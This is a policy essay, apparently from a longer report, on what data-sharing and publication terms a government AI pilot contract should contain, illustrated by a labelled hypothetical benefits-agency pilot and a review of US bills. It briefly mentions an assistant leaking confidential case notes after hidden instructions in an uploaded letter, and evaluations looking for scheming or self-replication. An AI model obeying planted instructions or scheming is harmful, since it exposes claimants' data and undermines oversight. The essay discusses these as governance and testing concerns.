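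The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise that a developer will not sue or suspend researchers who test its product in good faith and follow certain rules. These might include reporting a dangerous flaw privately before making it public and leaving other users' data alone. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar promises from many companies and some protection under Justice Department policy. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same in AI.

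A developer could reasonably fear that a criminal would claim to be a researcher when caught. The rules can deal with much of this problem, because someone who sells an attack or uses it on a stranger has plainly broken them. Compliance is harder to check during a test. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may want to watch the researcher's activity to make sure it stays within the rules, and will then see the test questions.

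A safe harbour would cost the government almost nothing and would help researchers reproduce failures that an agency had described only in general terms. It would not open any records, and a model may have changed before researchers test it. It also would not help researchers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to work on government transcripts. If they found an urgent danger in the transcripts and the host refused to act, a developer's promise about its public product would not protect them when they warned anyone else.

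## What terms should a public AI test or pilot contain?

An agency should settle who gets the test data before it signs the contract, because that is when it has the most influence over the vendor. No known trial has compared different terms, so any specific deadline is a matter of judgement, but a hypothetical pilot illustrates what each choice would do.

Suppose a benefits agency tries an AI assistant from 1 March to 31 August 2027. Officials use it to draft replies to claimants, which produces 50,000 transcripts. The agency also writes 600 test questions and keeps 200 of them from the vendor as a held-out test set. Officials log 120 errors, mostly invented appeal deadlines that they catch before posting the letters. They also report eight serious incidents. In five, a claimant received a wrong deadline. In two, the assistant put one claimant's details into another's letter. In the other,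 instructions hidden in an uploaded letter made the assistant reveal confidential case notes.

### Delivery and the government's licence

For a pilot of this size, the vendor should copy the records every week to storage that the agency controls. A report at the end would be cheap, but the agency could not check its figures. A right to request transcripts later is better, but it fails if the vendor has already deleted them. With weekly copies, the agency has to protect 50,000 conversations about people's money and health, so the contract should also set a date for deleting them.

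The contract should list the records one by one. *Best Practice* (2026), the July guidance from the national institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs. They should also record the model version, the company running it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. If another AI model scores the answers, they should keep its logs too. The agency should also list safety-filter scores and blocked requests, which a vendor might otherwise treat as its own technical data.

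The guidance also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final. Without labels, someone could run the 200 held-out questions five times and publish only the best score.

Vendors will readily accept a licence that lets the agency use the data internally. That is enough for the agency to decide whether to buy the assistant, but not to show another department what went wrong. A licence for government purposes would let it share the data with other departments, but not with a university working on its own initiative. Unlimited rights in everything the pilot produces would let it share the data with both.

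A vendor worried that its confidential material will appear in the transcripts can list that material before the pilot starts. Each entry should be specific, such as "the instructions file dated 3 February 2027", because an entry like "all technical information" would let the vendor withhold almost anything.

### Safety fixes and training

The contract should let the vendor use pilot data to serve the agency and to repair faults that could mislead or harm people or expose their information. If the vendor can use the data only to serve the agency, it may leave a fault found in the pilot unrepaired in the product it sells to hospitals. Allowing any "product improvement" would go too far, because it would give the vendor claimants' conversations as free market research. The vendor should keep a list of the records it used for repairs and tell the agency within 30 days what it changed. If another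 company made the underlying model, the vendor should be able to send that company the failure records too.

A ban on all training could keep the vendor from fixing failures, because developers often correct a model by training it further. The contract could instead let the vendor train on the 128 failure records after removing personal details, but not on the other transcripts. In the United States, this term could also serve as the explicit consent that federal policy requires before a vendor trains a commercial model on an agency's non-public data.

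The vendor should never train on the 200 held-out questions. A model trained on the 120 errors may learn to answer those cases and still fail on similar ones, and the agency needs unseen questions to detect this. The contract can forbid the vendor to store or inspect the held-out questions, although the agency will have trouble verifying compliance if the test runs on the vendor's computers.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* mentions one partial safeguard for the 400 other questions, the canary string. This is a unique sequence of characters that an evaluator puts in a test file. If a model can later reproduce the string, the file was probably in its training data. A developer could remove the string before training, so a model's failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the file wasn't used.

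### Review before publication

The terms should give the vendor a fixed period to identify secrets and factual mistakes before the agency publishes, and should let the agency publish if the vendor doesn't respond by the deadline. This helps keep the agency from releasing something dangerous or wrong, without giving the vendor a veto it could use to suppress the results of the whole pilot.

The terms' default matters because it decides what happens when one party fails to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework under which CAISI must test a model before release, but the developer may release it if CAISI misses the deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore have little power. An agency running a pilot would also have little power if it needed the vendor's signature and the vendor never answered.

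Thirty days is a reasonable time for the vendor to review the 128 failure records, but not the whole archive of 50,000 transcripts. The failure records would take about 21 hours to read, even at ten minutes each. At two minutes each, the transcripts would take about 1,667 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

### Disputes over redaction

If the vendor decides what to redact, it can hide embarrassing answers by calling them trade secrets. An agency that wants to look open has an incentive to redact too little, and it may not recognise a real trade secret. US officials also risk breaking the Trade Secrets Act if they release a trade secret without authority.

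The contract could require the vendor to give a reason for each cut it proposes. It could also name an independent reviewer, whom the agency and the vendor would choose and pay jointly. The reviewer would have to rule on disputed cuts within ten working days. During the review, the agency would publish everything that nobody disputes. The vendor would also consent in advance to publication of whatever the reviewer clears, which gives officials the legal authority to publish it.

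This could still fail if the reviewer depends on AI companies for other work, or if the vendor disputes every line. The contract could limit such disputes by making the vendor pay for each challenge it loses.

### Release dates

The contract can set a date for publishing the record of a fault and let the independent reviewer extend it, 60 days at a time, because of a specific danger. Publishing only once the vendor has fixed the fault would protect users while an attack still works, but a vendor could then keep the record secret by never fixing it. A date that couldn't be extended would prevent this, but might arrive before a difficult repair is ready.

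For the benefits pilot, the dates could be:

| Data | Early recipients | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and the 400 open questions | Agency and vendor | 30 September 2027 |
| 120 errors, with personal details removed | Vendor, within a week of each error | 29 November 2027 |
| Eight serious incidents | Vendor and an independent reporting body, within 72 hours | Within 90 days of each report, unless the reviewer grants an extension |
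| Records of fixes | Agency, within 30 days of each change | With the failure they concern |
| 200 held-out questions | Approved reviewers, under controlled access | When the agency replaces them, or by 31 August 2029 |
| All 50,000 transcripts and their logs | Agency weekly; approved researchers from 29 November 2027 | Counts and selected examples only |

The reviewer would probably extend the date only for the incident with hidden instructions, since an attacker could use the same method against another office, which isn't true of the wrong appeal deadline.

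### Researcher access and sharing with other governments

Letting the vendor choose the researchers would reassure it but allow it to exclude its critics. If the agency chooses, it may favour people who will not embarrass it. An independent panel is slower and costs money, but it is the best choice for the full archive. The contract should give the panel 30 days to decide on each application.

It should also include an exception to the researchers' confidentiality agreements. If a researcher finds that the assistant is still giving claimants wrong deadlines and the agency does nothing, the researcher should be free to warn the regulator and other offices that use the product.

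Governments already run some tests together. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint test of AI agents led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, on problems including fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests that evaluators could send jailbreak details securely to the developer and the network's member institutions, but keep them out of public reports.

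Requiring the vendor's consent each time the agency shares a finding would protect the vendor's secrets, but could delay an urgent warning by weeks. Unlimited sharing would remove that delay but make leaks more likely. The contract could instead give the benefits agency standing permission to send security failures, without claimants' details, to a named list of governments. Each recipient would have to follow the same release dates and not share the information further. Findings about the wrong appeal deadlines may be useless to a country with different benefits law, but the hidden instructions could work in any office that uses the same product.

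### If the vendor withdraws or the agency cancels

Suppose the vendor leaves on 30 June, after officials have logged 80 errors. If vendors can take their data when they leave, any vendor with bad results has a reason to go. NIST's face recognition and ARIA programmes both keep data already collected, and the pilot should do the same. Withdrawal would stop new tests but not the release of old results. If records were delivered weekly, the agency would lose at most a week of them, even if the vendor cut off access on the day it left.

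Cancellation by the agency is harder to guard against. NIST, for example, finished a red-teaming report and then decided not to publish it. A contractual promise to publish is weak protection, because only the vendor could enforce it, and a vendor with bad scores would be glad not to.

The agency could instead give someone outside government an independent right to publish. For example, a university could run the 600-question test, receive the failure records each month, and be allowed to release them on the agreed dates even if the pilot ended early. US rules already limit agencies' power to restrict universities' reporting of unclassified basic or applied research. Officials could still classify the material or cancel the university's contract before it received anything useful, so the university should start receiving records in the first month.

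### Three sets of terms compared

The agency could sign the vendor's standard terms, publish everything, or set different levels of access for different kinds of data, as in the table of dates. In this example, the standard terms let the vendor keep the logs and use them to improve its products. The terms also forbid customers from publishing performance tests, and the vendor deletes the agency's conversations 30 days after the pilot ends. Some real vendors offer customers better terms.

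| | Vendor's standard terms | Full publication | Graded access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency** | A summary on 31 August; can view conversations until 30 September | All records every week | All records every week |
| **Vendor** | All its logs immediately, for any product use; could read all 600 questions as they arrive | Its logs immediately; all 600 questions on 30 September | Failure records within a week, for safety fixes; may not store or train on the held-out questions |
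| **Rival developers** | Nothing | Everything on 30 September, including free training data | Scores and 400 questions on 30 September; the errors by 29 November |
| **Researchers** | Nothing, unless they test the public product | Everything on 30 September | The same public data as rivals; approved researchers can analyse all transcripts from 29 November |

The standard terms are quick to sign and may be enough for a two-week trial with invented claimants, but in a six-month pilot with real claimants they leave control of the evidence with the party that has the most reason to hide it.

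In theory, full publication gives researchers the most data, but it would be hard to carry out. Removing personal details from 50,000 transcripts, at five minutes each, would take staff about 4,167 hours, or roughly two and a half working years. If they missed an identifying detail in one transcript out of 1,000, the agency would expose people in 50 conversations. In many countries, that risk alone would make publication unlawful. The agency would also have to write 200 new held-out questions before its next test.

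Graded access costs more to run than the vendor's terms because it needs the reviewer, the panel and the secure system. It can also become more secretive if officials move every doubtful record into a more restricted category. The contract should therefore put each record at the most open level its category allows unless someone gives a written reason for restricting it further.

The vendor can fairly complain that its rivals learn from its errors for free. But the public benefits if rivals avoid the same errors, and the agency can make this fairer by applying the same terms to every vendor it tests. Graded access is worth the effort for this pilot because a trial with 20 officials would need only weekly exports, a short list of failures and a publication date.

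### What the published record should contain

The contract should name the fields that the published record must contain, because a guarantee of publication alone can produce a useless web page. Reuel and colleagues found that the typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items in their reporting scheme. For results that both developers and outsiders had reported, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce a result, and the developers had filled in none.

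Canada's minimum list includes the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. For the benefits pilot, a record could contain:

- **Purpose:** whether trained officials can safely use the assistant to draft replies. The results do not cover claimants using it alone.
- **System:** the vendor, model version, settings, standing instructions and active safeguards, with the date of every update. If the vendor repaired a fault in May, results from April and June concern different systems.
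- **Method:** how the agency wrote the questions, who scored the answers, and how often human checkers agreed with any AI scorer.
- **Results:** scores with their uncertainty, and failures with the number of sessions.
- **Failures:** for each one, the input, the answer, the correct answer and the repair.
- **Interests:** any discount or free licences from the vendor, and who paid the evaluator.
- **Omissions:** what the agency withheld, for which reason and until when.

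Suppose the assistant answers 170 of the 200 held-out questions correctly, or 85%. With only 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 89%. A rival that scored 88% on the same test would not clearly be better.

The average can also hide the most serious weakness. If 40 of the questions concern appeals and the assistant gets only 24 right, it scores 60% on appeals, compared with 91% on the other 160. *Evaluation Cards* traces each score through five levels, from a family of tests down to a particular subset and scoring rule, so a reader who saw "85% on benefits questions" could also find "60% on appeals". With so few appeals questions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, so the agency would also know to add more of them.

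The 120 logged errors need similar care, because they include only the mistakes that officials noticed. The error rate of 0.24%, found by dividing 120 by 50,000, may therefore be too low. If the agency had trained staff check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and they found 12 errors, the estimate for the whole pilot would be about 600 errors, with a plausible range of roughly 340 to 1,040. At ten minutes per transcript, the check would take one person about a month. A researcher would probably learn more from it than from another 120 errors that somebody happened to notice.

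It would also help to let a second, independent team rerun the 200 questions under controlled access. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings can explain some of these gaps, which is a good reason to publish the settings.

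Neither source was designed for a pilot like this one. *Evaluation Cards* mostly organises benchmark results. The international network's guidance covers only automated tests of models, mainly using existing questions, and excludes agents and deliberate attacks. UK AISI notes that evaluators have not agreed on best practice for testing whole AI systems. The agency would have to add what officials did with each answer, since an invented deadline is much less serious if officials always check deadlines before posting a letter.

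### Who could impose these terms?

The benefits agency could put all of these terms in its contract without waiting for a new law. Many companies sell office assistants, so it could choose another vendor if the first refused. But an agency that drafts the terms alone will pay for a lot of legal work, and the next agency may repeat it. A central purchasing body could write a standard annex and require it for free pilots too. In the United States, the General Services Administration's AI clause already includes some of the terms on ownership and vendor use, but not a publication date or a route for researchers.

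Research funders could impose similar terms on testbeds through grant conditions. For example, a funder could hold back $200,000 of a $2 million grant until the university running the testbed deposited its test records in the agreed format. That would work better than a general promise to share, provided someone at the funder checks the records. The conditions would not bind a developer outside the grant whose model the university had tested through the public product.

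Legislatures can bind developers that would refuse a contract or a grant. They can also set publication requirements before companies submit any data, which reduces later disputes about trade secrets. But legislatures are slow, and a law written for the most dangerous models may contain no useful rules for an ordinary benefits assistant.

### What the bills in Congress would do

Three US bills would regulate the most capable AI models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who tests the models, whether a company needs approval before release, and whether the government sets binding safety standards.

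The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed terms on evaluation records. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. Licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set up a secure way to receive their reports and protect trade secrets. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports.

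The bill also requires justifications for redactions and lets the Under Secretary set standards for them. Agencies could put the same requirement in pilot contracts now. But the bill's list of regulations that the Under Secretary must or may write doesn't mention transcripts or access for outside researchers. Under that text, the government could receive a long assessment while researchers read a redacted version without the supporting evidence.

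The July bill also covers some incidents that caused no injury, including loss of control of a model, so it might have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would have 72 hours to report, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong. The public could use the same confidential channel, but the post criticises the bill for not protecting whistleblowers. The bill's definition of an incident concerns model theft, loss of control and catastrophic risks, so it would almost certainly exclude the benefits pilot's eight incidents.

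Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two original sponsors, has since revised it, so these details may have changed. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises incident reporting and more transparency but does not specify which test results the public would see. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the discussion draft's measures would take 18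 months to start.

The choice of tester would affect who can later obtain the data. Outsiders could probably request government evaluators' scores and notes under the Freedom of Information Act, though its exemptions might prevent their release. A private organisation could keep the transcripts and send the government only its conclusions. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that government testing could also be faster and more independent, given that there are only about five frontier developers. If Congress prefers private testers, it should require them to deposit their full records with the government.

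An earlier Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create a testing programme to give Congress "empirical data" for overseeing AI, but the resulting plan for Congress would only summarise and analyse test outcomes, including signs of scheming or self-replication. That may be enough for legislators, but researchers could not use a summary to check whether an agent had really schemed or the scorer had misread a transcript.

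In November, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act asked for comments on their forthcoming text. They could add a public register of government evaluations, like the one for clinical trials, in which each entry gives a date for releasing the results.
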